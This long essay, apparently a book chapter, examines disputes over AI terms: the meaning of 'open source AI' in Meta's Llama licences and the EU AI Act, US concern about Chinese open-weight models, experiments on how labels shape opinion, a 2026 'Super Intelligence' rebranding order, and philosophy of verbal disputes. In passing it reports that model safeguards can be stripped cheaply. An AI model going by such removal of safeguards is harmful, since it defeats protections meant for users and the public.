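With the weights and the code that runs them, a company can use the model on its own machines and adapt it by training it further. The training code shows researchers how the developer filtered the training data. If they also have the data, they can check whether it includes questions from an exam used to test the model.

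People who have the files may use them only as the licence allows. The licence might permit any use or forbid commercial use.

A model has open weights if the public can download its weights, whatever the terms. In October 2024, the Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, published a definition of "open source AI" that requires much more.

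| Part of the release | Open weights | Open source AI |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Required | Required |
| Code that runs the model | Not required, though common | Required |
| Code for processing data and training | Not required | Required in full |
| Training data | Not required | Detailed information about all of it |
| Rights of users | Whatever the licence grants | To use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose |

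The Initiative applies the same standard to the parts of a system. A developer can't call its weights "open source weights" unless it also publishes the code used to produce them and information about the training data.

### The data, or information about the data

The definition's most disputed requirement is about training data. Developers must give enough information for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system". They must describe all the data, including any they can't share, and explain where it came from and how they selected, labelled and filtered it. They must also list the data that is publicly available or that others can get from third parties, even for a fee.

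Suppose a hospital trains a model on 200,000 patient scans that privacy law forbids it to share. The hospital can still meet the definition by publishing the weights, the code and a full description of the scans. A second hospital could use these to assemble a similar set from its own patients and train a comparable model.

The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* defends this choice by analogy with software. Open-source software must include its source code in the form a programmer would prefer for making changes. Volunteers who analysed existing AI systems for the Initiative concluded that the code for training and data processing matters more for changing a model than the data does. The Initiative adds that the law often lets a developer train on data but not share it, and that a text in the public domain in one country may be under copyright in another. The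 Initiative expects that open source AI would survive only in a tiny niche if it had to include all its data.

Some people wanted all the data anyway, arguing, according to the Initiative, that anything less compromises reproducibility, transparency and security. The Initiative replies that its software definition doesn't demand full reproducibility either, and that even a model's creators find it hard to repeat a training run reliably.

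This reply is stronger for the freedom to change a model than for the freedom to study it. The definition includes both, and the Initiative concedes that training data is important for study. If the first hospital had mislabelled a thousand scans without noticing, its description of the data wouldn't reveal the mistake, but an outsider with the scans might find it without repeating the training.

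The two sides may disagree less than they seem to. The Initiative says in its answers that developers must share any training data that others are free to copy and pass on, although the definition itself requires only a list of public data and where to get it. If developers follow the stricter reading, the dispute is mainly about data they can't legally share.

If both sides stopped saying "open source", they could still disagree about whether the hospital's model deserves the same recognition as one whose training data is public. Part of that disagreement is about how many useful models people could train on open data alone, which experience can test. The rest is about how much reproducibility to give up so that open models exist in fields like medicine.

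### Llama and the older definition

The Open Source Initiative's dispute with Meta over its Llama models is about licence restrictions and has little to do with training data. When Meta called Llama 2 open source in 2023, the Initiative's *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source* welcomed the release but said Meta was confusing open source with "resources available to some users under some conditions". *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source* later made the same complaint about Llama 3. It added that the licence already failed the Initiative's definition for software, so the new AI definition wasn't needed to see the problem. Under the software definition, a licence can't discriminate against particular people or groups, or restrict the fields in which they use the software.

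Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) contains restrictions of both kinds. A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users in the month before Llama 4's release must ask Meta for a separate licence, which Meta can refuse. A messaging company with 710 million users in March 2025 would therefore need permission, but a start-up that grew from 10 million users that month to 800 million in 2027 would not.

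Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* also withholds rights to the multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from people who live in the EU and companies based there. Meta blamed "regulatory uncertainties" over the AI Act, according to The Decoder's *Meta releases first multimodal Llama 4 models*. The restriction depends on the employer, so a programmer in Berlin may build with these models for an American company but not for a German one. Meta also forbids everyone from using Llama to run critical infrastructure, and its *Troubleshooting & FAQ* gives the example of an electric company managing a city's grid.

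In that FAQ, Meta doesn't answer yes or no to the question of whether Llama models are open source. It says they come under a "bespoke commercial license" that balances open access with protection against misuse. That explanation fits the rule about power grids but not the 700-million-user rule, since large companies aren't obviously more likely to misuse a model, but they are more likely to compete with Meta.

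The view that one side has the meaning right is more plausible here than it was for "AGI". The Initiative's definition of open-source software existed long before Llama, and Llama's licence plainly doesn't meet it. Meta could reply that model weights aren't software, and in 2023 the Initiative itself only assumed for the sake of argument that "open source" applies to language models. But it is hard to see why the difference between weights and software would make it acceptable for a licence to discriminate between users.

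The question about training data is different, because the Initiative had to choose what the term should mean. It says that when it began work on the AI definition, nobody had a clear answer about which form of an AI system people need in order to modify it. The people who wanted all the data therefore weren't misusing an established term.

### What the label is worth in Europe

In the EU, developers who release a general-purpose model under a "free and open-source licence" have fewer legal duties. *Article 53*, part of the European Commission's online guide to the AI Act, exempts them from preparing technical documentation for regulators and information for companies that build on the model. Developers based outside the EU also needn't appoint a representative there. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* lists further exemptions elsewhere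 in the Act.

On August 24, 2026, three weeks after gaining the power to enforce these duties, the EU's AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that the office expects providers to have drafted their documentation and appointed a representative. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

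The Act doesn't define "open source", and Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) noted that this gave the Commission some room to interpret the term. A developer with a restrictive licence therefore had a reason to argue for a broad interpretation. In July 2025 the European Commission (2025) issued guidelines that interpreted it fairly strictly. Under these guidelines, everyone must be free to obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. A licence doesn't qualify if it allows only research or non-commercial use, forbids redistribution, or requires companies with more than a certain number of users to get extra permission. Llama 4's licence includes this last requirement.

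Developers also can't charge for the model, even indirectly. A company would lose the exemption if it offered the model only on its own website and showed users paid advertisements there. It could sell optional support or a premium version without losing the exemption.

The Commission is more lenient than the Initiative in other ways. It requires the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, but not the training code. It also lets a licence forbid uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, as long as the limits are proportionate and don't single anyone out unfairly. Meta's ban on using its models to run power grids might meet the Commission's conditions, but it conflicts with the Initiative's requirement that people be free to use a system "for any purpose".

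The exemption leaves some disclosure duties in place. The Commission observes that an open-source release may reveal little about a model's training data, so all providers must publish a summary of that data and have a copyright policy. Someone who cares mainly about data can get part of what they want from the law without winning the argument over "open source". Models with systemic risk, a category that depends partly on training compute, get no exemption, so the label brings the least legal benefit to developers of the most capable models.

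The label's effect on a company's reputation is harder to establish, but both sides behave as if it has one. The Initiative accuses Meta of "open washing", or claiming credit for openness without granting the freedoms it entails. The label may also attract political support. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reported in September on legislation to promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. If such a law left the term undefined, American developers would have a new reason to argue about who qualifies.

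### Two models from the same company

In August 2026 Meta released Muse Glimmer, a model small enough to run on a personal computer. *Meta launches open AI model* (Davison, 2026) reports that Meta published the weights under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute them, including commercially. Whether Muse Glimmer counts as open depends on the definition much more than it does for Llama 4.

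| Definition | Llama 4 | Muse Glimmer |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Yes | Yes |
| EU exemption | No, because of the rule on large companies | Yes, if Meta also publishes the required information on architecture and use, and the model has no systemic risk |
| The Initiative's open source AI | No, because the licence restricts who may use it and for what | Only if Meta also publishes the full training code and information about the data |
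| Open source with all the data | No | Only if Meta also publishes the training data |

The Initiative's old complaint about Llama's licence doesn't apply to Muse Glimmer, because Meta released it under a different one. That part of the dispute ended for this model without anyone agreeing on a new definition. But a reader who sees only "open source" still can't tell whether the training data is available. *Meta's 'open source' Muse Glimmer model can run on a single computer* (Dent, 2026) has "open source" in quotation marks in its title.

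Two months later, Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) used the narrower label, "open-weight", in its title. The Initiative had asked for something close to this in 2023, when it wanted Meta to correct its description of Llama 2. By the time of Llama 3, the Initiative was also urging people to press Meta to change the licence, so a new label alone might not have satisfied the Initiative.

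Separate labels can't prevent misunderstanding when people use them interchangeably, as many still do with "open source" and "open weights". Geo News' *Meta launches new AI model Muse Glimmer as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) reported in a single sentence that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wanted lower barriers for "open-source" models and that his company had released an "open-weight" one.

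### Chinese open-weight models

A report of November 20, 2026 shows people arguing about open models while hardly disagreeing over the label. The Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China investigated why American companies such as Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, use Chinese open-weight models. They found that companies choose these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the leading American ones.

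The chairmen see some of the same features as dangers. A company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products. The users of those products may never learn where the model came from. Anyone can strip out a model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. The chairmen were especially worried about a model from the Chinese company Zhipu. An American developer had reported that the model could build complete cyber-attacks about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

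The chairmen also fear that American companies will come to depend on Chinese models. They compare the models to equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Small American phone carriers bought that equipment because it was affordable and worked, and Congress later set up a $5 billion program to replace it. The chairmen note that some new Chinese licences make certain large commercial users negotiate separate agreements. The Initiative objects to a similar rule in Llama's licence because it treats users unequally, whoever the developer is, whereas the chairmen object because a Chinese developer could raise the price or cut off access once American companies rely on its model.

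But the chairmen aren't against open weights as such. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) says the committees also examined whether American companies have an alternative to expensive or proprietary American models and cheap Chinese ones. Smalley (2026) writes in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the report recommends an American open-weight initiative and recommends barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. An American initiative would give companies another supplier, but it would do less about stripped safeguards, since anyone could also download an American model with the same hacking capabilities and remove its protections.

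Under the proposed ban, a government contractor would need to know where a model was developed, not whether it was open source. The chairmen also want an "AI bill of materials", presumably so buyers can identify the models in a product even after someone has renamed them.

### What the new labels settled

The public can clearly download Llama 4, and "open-weight" is a convenient way to say so. Separate labels work well for someone who just wants to know which files are available, but they are less helpful to a developer who wants the legal relief or good reputation that comes with "open source", because "open-weight" may bring neither.

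The people in these disputes seem to rank their aims differently. Those who wanted all the training data put reproducibility first. The Initiative gives more weight to the freedom to modify a model, and to having open models in fields where data is private. With its Llama licence, Meta favours wide commercial use, except by companies that were already very large. The Commission wants to encourage innovation but will accept limits on use for safety. The chairmen put national security ahead of the savings that attract American companies.

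These rankings don't explain everything. For instance, the people who wanted all the data and the chairmen both appeal to security, but they have different dangers in mind. Inspectors with access to the training data might find a flaw that ordinary tests miss, and the chairmen do worry that Chinese models contain such flaws. But publishing the data would not stop a criminal from removing the model's safeguards. If Zhipu released all its data and code under the most permissive licence available, its model would satisfy every definition of "open source" discussed here, and the chairmen would still want it kept out of federal contracts.

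## Does the choice of word change what the public attends to?

People often argue over AI terms because they think the choice of word affects what the public pays attention to. Albergotti feared that work on bioweapon risks would suffer if people linked "AI safety" with fights over diversity. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, claims more generally that the terms we use for AI misdirect public concern. If words have no such effect, fighting over "AI safety" to influence public opinion is probably wasted effort. Researchers can test for the effect by giving similar groups the same information under different names.

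A word might affect what people pay attention to, what they think of a technology, or which policies they support. Any of these might change without the others. For example, someone who reads about "AI security" instead of "AI safety" might trust AI less but think about it no more often and support the same laws. To measure attention, a researcher would have to record what people choose to read, or which problems they name unprompted.

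### "Algorithm", "computer program" and "artificial intelligence"

*Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments run before the release of ChatGPT. In the first, 397 English speakers, most of them British, each saw one of ten terms for a system that makes or supports decisions. Given only the term, they rated how familiar, complex or competent the system seemed.

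| Quality rated | Variation in ratings explained by the term | How people rated "artificial intelligence" |
|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 44% | Less familiar than "computer" or "algorithm", more familiar than "robot" |
| Tangibility | 36% | Less tangible than "computer" or "robot", more tangible than "algorithm" |
| Competence | 18% | More competent than "algorithm" or "automated system" |
| Controllability | 14% | Less controllable than "computer", "computer program" or "robot" |
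| Human-like qualities | 14% | More human-like than most of the other terms |
| Complexity | 11% | More complex than "computer" or "automated system" |

The figures in the middle column would be 100% if the ratings had depended only on the term. Some of the effects are large, but the ten terms differ in meaning. A robot has a body and an algorithm doesn't, so people who found "robot" more tangible were right about what the word means.

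The same participants also rated, on a five-point scale, whether the system would be better or worse than a human at thirteen tasks. The term made no significant difference to these ratings. The largest gap between "artificial intelligence" and any other term was 0.14 points, whereas people rated the systems 1.7 points lower at diagnosing mental illness than at identifying faces. Langer and colleagues suspect that the comparison with humans led people to treat every term as just "not a human".

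The second experiment, with 622 people, is a better test because Langer and colleagues changed only what they called the decision-maker, using six terms for a system and, for comparison, "a manager". In one story, a system at a factory used records of past breakdowns to decide which machine part a worker should check. In the other, a system at a call centre judged a worker's performance from recordings of his calls.

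Overall, people thought the decision was fairer when it came from an "algorithm" or a "sophisticated statistical model" than when it came from "artificial intelligence". They also trusted those two, and a "robot", more than "artificial intelligence". But the term made no difference on seven questions about the procedure, such as whether it was free of bias. Of the six terms, "sophisticated statistical model" got the best ratings for fairness and trust when the system judged Chris's work, but the worst when it assigned him a job, so someone who wanted the public to trust AI more couldn't rely on any one of these terms.

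The choice of term may also have affected what researchers concluded. An earlier study by Lee found that people trusted an algorithm to assign work about as much as they trusted a human manager. Langer and colleagues got the same result with "computer program" and "robot". With the other four terms, including Lee's word "algorithm", people trusted the system significantly less than the manager. Some of this contrast may be due to chance, since one difference can just reach statistical significance while a similar one just misses it.

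The two experiments show that a term can affect how fair or trustworthy a system seems to people who know little else about it, but neither measured attention or support for policy.

### Studies that found little or no effect

Critics of AI coverage often object to language that makes AI systems sound like people. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether such language changes opinions. Between January and May 2026, 718 Americans read seven or eight pages of excerpts from published articles about either large language models or the systems that recommend films and products. Some read a version that described the systems in human terms, and others read one that avoided such terms. For example, one version said that nobody fully understands how language models "think", and the other replaced this with the mechanisms behind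 them.

Before and after reading, participants answered questions about who was responsible when AI caused harm, whether humans might lose control of it, whether it would replace doctors and teachers, how well safety testing works, and whether AI is good for society. When the results for both kinds of system were combined, the evidence favoured no meaningful difference between the two versions on twelve of the thirteen outcomes. The evidence was inconclusive on the thirteenth, whether AI would become as good as human teachers.

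To check whether reading a few pages could change people's minds at all, Hou and colleagues gave another 97 people articles about the catastrophic risks of AI. These readers ended up with a worse view of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. Their answers about society were about 147,000 times more probable if opinions had changed than if they hadn't, and the figure for safety testing was about 37. Both numbers measure the strength of the evidence, not how far opinions moved. The result about society is also more secure, because people answered the same single question before and after reading, whereas the questions about testing differed. Even for these readers, the evidence was inconclusive on whether opinions about humans losing control of AI had changed.

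An article's content therefore seems to have mattered more than its style. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that years of exposure might have an effect that one session doesn't, and that a small effect could matter across a whole population. They also cite two earlier studies with similar results. In one, human-like descriptions made no overall difference to how much people trusted AI products. In the other, calling the AI in cars "trustworthy" or "reliable" also had no overall effect.

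The experiment varied whole passages, so it doesn't directly test a term like "AGI". But if rewriting seven pages hardly affects opinion, the tone of a single word probably won't do much. A word might have more effect by changing what readers think the text is about. For example, readers may picture a different machine when an article uses "superintelligence" instead of "AI".

One survey suggests that people picture different things when they hear different terms. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports that in 2023 the public's median guess was two years until AGI but five until "human-level AI", even though the two terms are usually supposed to mean much the same thing. The median for "superintelligence" was also five years, although forecasters normally expect it to come after human-level AI. These figures leave out everyone who answered "never", and that share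 may have differed between terms, so the three-year gap is only a hint that the word mattered.

The study that comes closest to measuring attention is *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025), which surveyed a nationally representative sample of 3,861 people about a news article on a proposed public policy. When a label said that AI had produced the article, readers thought it less accurate and were less interested in the policy, but they supported the policy just as much. However, the label gave readers new information about where the article came from, whereas calling the same system "AI" or "an algorithm" does not.

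### The order to say "Super Intelligence"

President Trump's order of September 29, 2026, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026), directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "AI" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents. Existing laws, regulations, contracts and grants keep "AI", according to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*.

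The order defines Super Intelligence using the existing federal definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans have set, so a spam filter would count. The order gives a new name to the same set of systems, whereas people in the disputes over "AGI", "AI safety" and "open source" argue about what an existing term covers.

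The official reasons concern accuracy. According to the order, quoted in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026), the best systems now do much more than imitate or automate parts of human intelligence. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Trump also held a vote on his social network, Truth Social, in which "super intelligence" beat "superior intelligence" with 65% of more than 50,000 votes. Those were the only two options, so nobody could vote to keep "artificial intelligence".

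Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026) quotes Politico, which called the order an effort to rebrand the technology while others were calling for limits on its development. eNCA's *AI rebrand unlikely to win over sceptical public, experts warn* (2026) reports that Jean-Pierre Dube, a marketing professor at the University of Chicago, said the White House was worried that a backlash against AI and data centres could hurt economic growth and give China the lead. It also reports experts' doubts that a new name would help. If Dube is right, the administration hopes that a word can change support for a policy, an effect that none of the experiments on AI terms tested.

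Some critics object to the term "Super Intelligence" itself. Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, points out that "superintelligence" was already a term of art, which AI companies usually write as one word and reserve for hypothetical systems. The two terms sound the same in speech, so a senator who wants to ban superintelligence and an official who praises Super Intelligence may seem to be arguing about the same machines when they aren't.

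Trump complained at the United Nations about the word "artificial". Litt (2026), in *Why Trump’s Rebrand of Artificial Intelligence to Super Intelligent Matters*, would prefer a change in the other direction, arguing that our language about AI already stresses the intelligence too much and the artifice too little.

Others dispute Trump's authority to choose the word. Thorne (2026), in *Intelligence(s) rebranded*, asks whether names for technologies should come from consensus or decree. Trump has called people who still say "artificial intelligence" the enemy, while Newsom has ordered California's agencies to keep using the term. Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, worries about the practical effects on companies, which may now find "SI" in federal guidance and "AI" in their contracts and in state law, and will have to work out each time whether the two terms cover the same systems.

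Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, guaranteed that Congress wouldn't use "SI" for AI in general. He would allow the term only for a frontier language model that had reached, or nearly reached, "the high bar of super intelligence". So the order has also led to a more familiar kind of dispute, over whether "super intelligence" covers something like a spam filter.

### Two months later

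In early December, Giella found that officials were mostly complying but that the old term still appeared. A State Department page described a supply-chain agreement as the department's "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" but later used "AI" four times. The Department of Energy announced awards for Super Intelligence in science, and half of the twelve Office of Science projects it listed had "AI" in their names. Researchers may have chosen those names themselves, so the names are weak evidence that officials ignored the order. Trump was still promoting the new term on December 4, though he added that "sometimes it might be too super."

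The order also gave Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, 60 days, until November 28, to propose a legal definition of Super Intelligence and any changes to the existing definition of AI. No proposal appears to have become public by December 6, when Giella was still using the borrowed definition to explain the term, though Kratsios may have submitted one privately. If Congress passed a definition with a different scope, the change would go beyond the name. Wiley expects any proposal to affect laws that authorise federal AI research and standards, so a narrower definition might leave some projects out.

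### What would show an effect on opinion

The polls published since the order don't measure the effect of the new name. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reported on October 8 that 64% of Americans held that view, but the poll used the old term, "AI". So did YouGov's November 5 question, *Do you think that the effects of AI on society will be...?* (2026). *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that more than half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. We can't compare that figure with the 64%, because the questions differ and the voters may have been thinking of something far more powerful than today's AI.

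*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys that asked about AI in different ways. In one, from the Pew Research Center, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose a middle answer. The shares varied with the wording, but every survey found more negative views than positive ones. The surveys differ in much more than their terms, but they suggest that a new name would need a larger effect than ordinary changes in wording to make positive views outnumber negative ones.

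Comparing polls from before and after September 29 wouldn't isolate the effect of the name either. Technology executives signed a separate accord with the White House the same day (Compton 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). Earlier that month, a researcher had resigned from Anthropic with a very public warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Either event could have changed opinions, whatever the government called the technology.

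A pollster could instead ask a random half of a sample about "AI" and the other half about "Super Intelligence", and give both halves the order's definition. The results might look like this.

| Answer (invented numbers) | "AI" | "Super Intelligence" |
|---|---|---|
| Names the technology, unprompted, as a top national problem a week later | 12% | 18% |
| Thinks it is developing too fast | 64% | 64% |
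| Supports compulsory safety tests | 70% | 70% |

In that case the name would have changed what people paid attention to, but not their attitudes or the policy they supported. The poll would need around 1,600 people in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points when opinion is about evenly split.

Suppose a third group heard "Super Intelligence" without the definition, and 75% of them said it was developing too fast, compared with 64% of those who heard the definition. The most likely explanation would be that many people in the third group were thinking of a different technology, and a sentence explaining the term would be enough to correct the misunderstanding.

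## Should the parties argue about priorities directly?

Knowing what "Super Intelligence" covers doesn't settle how fast the government should let companies develop the technology. Someone who holds the dissolution view can accept this and say that once the definitions are clear, any remaining disagreement is about priorities, which the parties should argue about without the disputed word.

### The case for dropping the word

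Ana and Ben are the invented advisers to a foundation that promised to open a fund for displaced workers "once AGI arrives". Ana says a new model is AGI, and Ben says it isn't. The case for dropping the word "AGI" has four premises.

1. Ana and Ben agree about the model and know each other's definitions, so apart from how to use "AGI", they disagree only about when to open the fund.
2. They can state that disagreement without the word "AGI".
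3. Stating it plainly helps them decide well, because each has to give reasons for spending the money now or saving it.
4. The foundation can act on their answer without deciding whether the model is AGI.

If all four are true, Ana and Ben should stop arguing about "AGI" and argue about the fund.

Chalmers gives similar advice to philosophers who argue over "physicalism", roughly the view that everything is physical. He thinks that if they separate two senses of the word and still disagree about which thesis is more important, they should argue about that openly. He would also replace questions like "What is belief?" with questions about roles, so that philosophers decide what they want the notion of belief to explain and then look for whatever explains it. Several things may turn out to explain different parts of it, and it matters little which of them is called "belief".

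The foundation wants to know when to start helping people who have lost their jobs. The number of unemployed office workers might be a better guide than any test of a model, but neither Ana's definition of AGI nor Ben's measures that number, and they had no reason to think of it while they were arguing about "AGI". A government deciding when to begin safety tests would need a different trigger.

### Where the two views part

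Plunkett and Sundell (2013) would count Ana and Ben's conflict over how to use "AGI" as a genuine disagreement. Chalmers sets that disagreement aside by stipulation, so he would call the same exchange wholly verbal.

We can apply the method of elimination to the word "verbal". If we stop using "verbal" and "genuine", both accounts still allow that Ana and Ben agree about the model, use "AGI" differently, want the foundation to use it differently, and have a good reason to care. It is hard to find a fact about the two advisers that the philosophers would still dispute. Plunkett and Sundell note that Chalmers makes a point about "torture" similar to theirs, and Chalmers remarks that there is no point having a verbal dispute about what "verbal dispute" means.

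But calling a dispute "verbal" also affects what people do. Cohnitz (2020) says in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* that the right response to a merely verbal dispute is to declare it over. Cohnitz thinks the parties have misunderstood each other and can easily settle the dispute by distinguishing what they mean. In an example Cohnitz takes from Brendan Balcerak Jackson, a German speaker denies that more than seven billion people live on Earth. He thinks the English word "billion" means a million million, as *Billion* does in German. Once somebody explains the English word, he has no objection left.

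Ana and Ben don't fit this description. They know each other's definitions, and as Cohnitz puts it, "You cannot talk past one another and know it." Cohnitz also identifies the subject of a dispute by the question both parties are trying to answer. Ana and Ben agree about what the model can do and are asking whether to open the fund. Chalmers can call their dispute verbal and still tell them to keep arguing about the money. But a foundation director who hears only that the dispute is "merely verbal" might end the discussion before they decide about the fund.

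The philosophers therefore differ mainly over what to call "verbal". They may also differ over what the parties should do next, but only slightly. Plunkett and Sundell present their account as a description of how people argue, and it doesn't commit them to thinking that people should argue for their views by disputing a word when they could state those views directly.

Cohnitz gives a reason to doubt that the remaining disagreement will always be clearer. In an example from Chalmers, humans see two apples on a table and count two objects, while Martians count three because they treat the pair as a further object. Chalmers suggests that they could speak of "h-objects" and "m-objects". Cohnitz replies that they might then disagree about which of these really exist, if each side has a basic concept of existence that the other can't acquire. They would still be talking past each other, and no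 new term would help.

Cohnitz doesn't discuss ethics, but something similar could happen to people who gave up the term "AI safety" and argued about which harms we ought to prevent first. They might discover that they have different basic concepts of what we "ought" to do. But they would already have had this problem while they were using the term, and giving it up would at least have helped them find it.

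### Reasons to keep arguing over the word

Most objections to dropping the word concern the premise that people can act without it. A contract or statute may make a consequence depend on one term. If the foundation had signed a contract to pay out "when AGI arrives", it couldn't tell a court that its advisers had replaced the word with a better question. The judge would have to decide what "AGI" meant in that contract, and shouldn't do so by asking whether present or future workers matter more. In such a case the parties shouldn't argue about priorities directly, at least in court.

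This objection holds while the text is unchanged. People need the word to apply the text, but it doesn't follow that they need it to decide what the text should say. Microsoft and OpenAI could replace the AGI clause with dates if both agreed. Legislators can also amend a statute, but they need a majority, and the new wording usually applies only to future cases.

People arguing over a word also can't always control who else bases decisions on it. Suppose two research groups each want £1 million from a fund whose officials read only proposals with "AI safety" in the title. Both groups might prefer the officials to ignore titles and compare the projects. But if only one group drops the phrase, the other gets the money, so neither has a reason to drop it on its own.

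That is a good reason to keep using "AI safety", but it doesn't show that arguing about the phrase helps the officials choose well. The reason also holds only if the officials respond to the phrase. In experiments by Langer and colleagues and by Hou and colleagues, different wording often did little to change people's opinions of AI, so anyone who says they need to keep a word should have evidence that their audience responds to it. A group can also put "AI safety" in a document's title and then state in the first paragraph which harm it wants to prevent and why that harm should come first.

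One objection to arguing about priorities directly is that people may find it easier to agree on a definition than on values. One legislator might vote to regulate models above a certain compute threshold because she fears engineered viruses, while another might vote for the same threshold because it spares small companies the paperwork. If they had tried to rank those aims first, they might not have passed any law.

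People who disagree about values can still agree on a definition if it gives each of them what they want in the cases they expect. Once they can foresee who will gain from a definition, they are likely to fight over it as hard as they would have fought over the values. A vague definition may only postpone the dispute, since people who agree to fund "AI safety" still have to divide the money. Sometimes they don't need a shared definition to work together. A donor who worries about bias and one who worries about catastrophe might both want a tool that shows why a model gave an answer, and they could fund it together without agreeing on what AI safety is or which harm is worse.

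### What it costs to argue through a word

Plunkett and Sundell list several motives for a metalinguistic negotiation, including the wish to advance a view about values without being accountable for it. Suppose a grant officer rejects a project on biased hiring by saying "That isn't AI safety." If the applicant asks why bias matters less than other harms, the officer can answer that nobody said it did, and that the fund only covers AI safety. An officer who had said "We put catastrophes first" would have to defend that ranking. But the officer may only be following the fund's rules, in which case the applicant should ask whoever wrote them.

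Outsiders can also mistake a choice about what counts as "safety" for a factual finding. A journalist who hears the officer's remark might report that experts don't consider biased hiring a safety problem, and readers might conclude that it does little harm.

Another risk is that the stronger party will decide how everyone uses the word. In *Agency, Power, and Injustice in Metalinguistic Disagreement*, Podosky imagines two chefs planning a menu. Fil, the junior chef, says that cows aren't food, because they are persons. Fig, the head chef, replies that of course cows are food. When she tires of the argument, she announces that in this restaurant, cows are food, and Fil defers to her.

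Podosky doesn't think unequal control over a word is always unfair. A trainee doctor, for instance, should normally defer to a senior doctor on medical terms. But Podosky thinks the control is unjust when it comes from prejudice against the other speaker's social group. For example, in a workplace run by men, a man who has touched a woman tells her that it was too trivial to count as sexual harassment, and she starts to doubt her own judgement. Podosky leaves open what else might make such control wrong, so we can't tell from this account whether an AI company wrongs an engineer by threatening to fire him for calling a fault a "safety incident".

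If Fil and Fig had argued directly about whether to serve beef, Fig would still have made the final decision. But everyone in the kitchen would have seen that she was choosing the menu, not correcting his use of "food".

In *Conceptual Domination*, Shields (2021) describes people who use institutions to impose a view of a concept because it serves their interests, whether or not the view is good. One example is a 2017 bill in the US Congress that was presented as a ban on pyramid schemes. Lobbyists for multi-level marketing companies, which sell through networks of independent distributors, helped draft it. The bill defined a pyramid scheme as a business that pays people for recruiting others rather than mainly for selling to "ultimate users", but it counted the distributors themselves as ultimate users. A company could therefore sell $10 million of vitamins entirely to its own distributors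 without being a pyramid scheme under the bill, even though courts had treated a lack of outside customers as a key sign of a pyramid scheme.

Shields suggests four signs that someone is doing this.

- They reason strikingly badly about the concept.
- They use their authority to settle the question.
- They avoid defending their view to people who know the subject.
- They hide what they stand to gain.

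None of these proves dishonesty, since honest people can also reason badly or forget to disclose an interest. Shields objects that Plunkett and Sundell treat speakers as sincerely trying to find the best use of a word. They reply that their account never required speakers to act in good faith.

Shields warns that debating such people about the concept may be pointless, and may help them look sincere. It may be more useful to expose their interests or organise against them, unless an undecided audience is listening. Arguing about priorities wouldn't persuade them either. But the bill's opponents could tell that audience what the bill would allow companies to do, without needing a theory of what a pyramid scheme really is. The same would be true if AI companies helped write a definition of "frontier model" that left out their own models.

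### Five steps for a reader

Someone who comes across a dispute over an AI term can work through it in this order.

1. Settle the facts, or agree on what evidence would settle them.
2. Separate the senses of the word, and put each into other words.
3. Ask what people or institutions will do if the label applies.
4. Ask whether they could make that decision without the label.
5. Argue about what remains.

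Suppose a city uses an AI model to screen applications for emergency rent grants. Under a city bylaw, the grants office can't refuse anyone without "human review". A caseworker looks at each refusal the model recommends and can overturn it. Lena, who runs the office, says every refusal gets human review, but Omar, who works for a tenants' group, says none does.

The model recommends 1,000 refusals a month. Caseworkers spend 90 seconds on each and overturn 20. Lena thinks they overturn so few because the model is accurate, while Omar thinks they are just clicking "confirm". To find out, the office has experienced staff decide one month's cases from scratch. They find the model was wrong in 60 cases, including the 20 that the caseworkers caught. So the model was right 94% of the time, and the caseworkers missed two-thirds of its mistakes.

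Lena uses "human review" to mean that a person sees the recommendation and can change it. Omar uses it to mean that a person reads the whole application and decides before seeing the recommendation. They can now agree that the office does what Lena describes and not what Omar describes.

Under the bylaw, a refusal without human review is void, so if Omar's reading is correct, the office will have to reopen every refusal it has made with the model's help. The label may also discourage applicants from appealing, because the office's letters tell them that their case had "human review".

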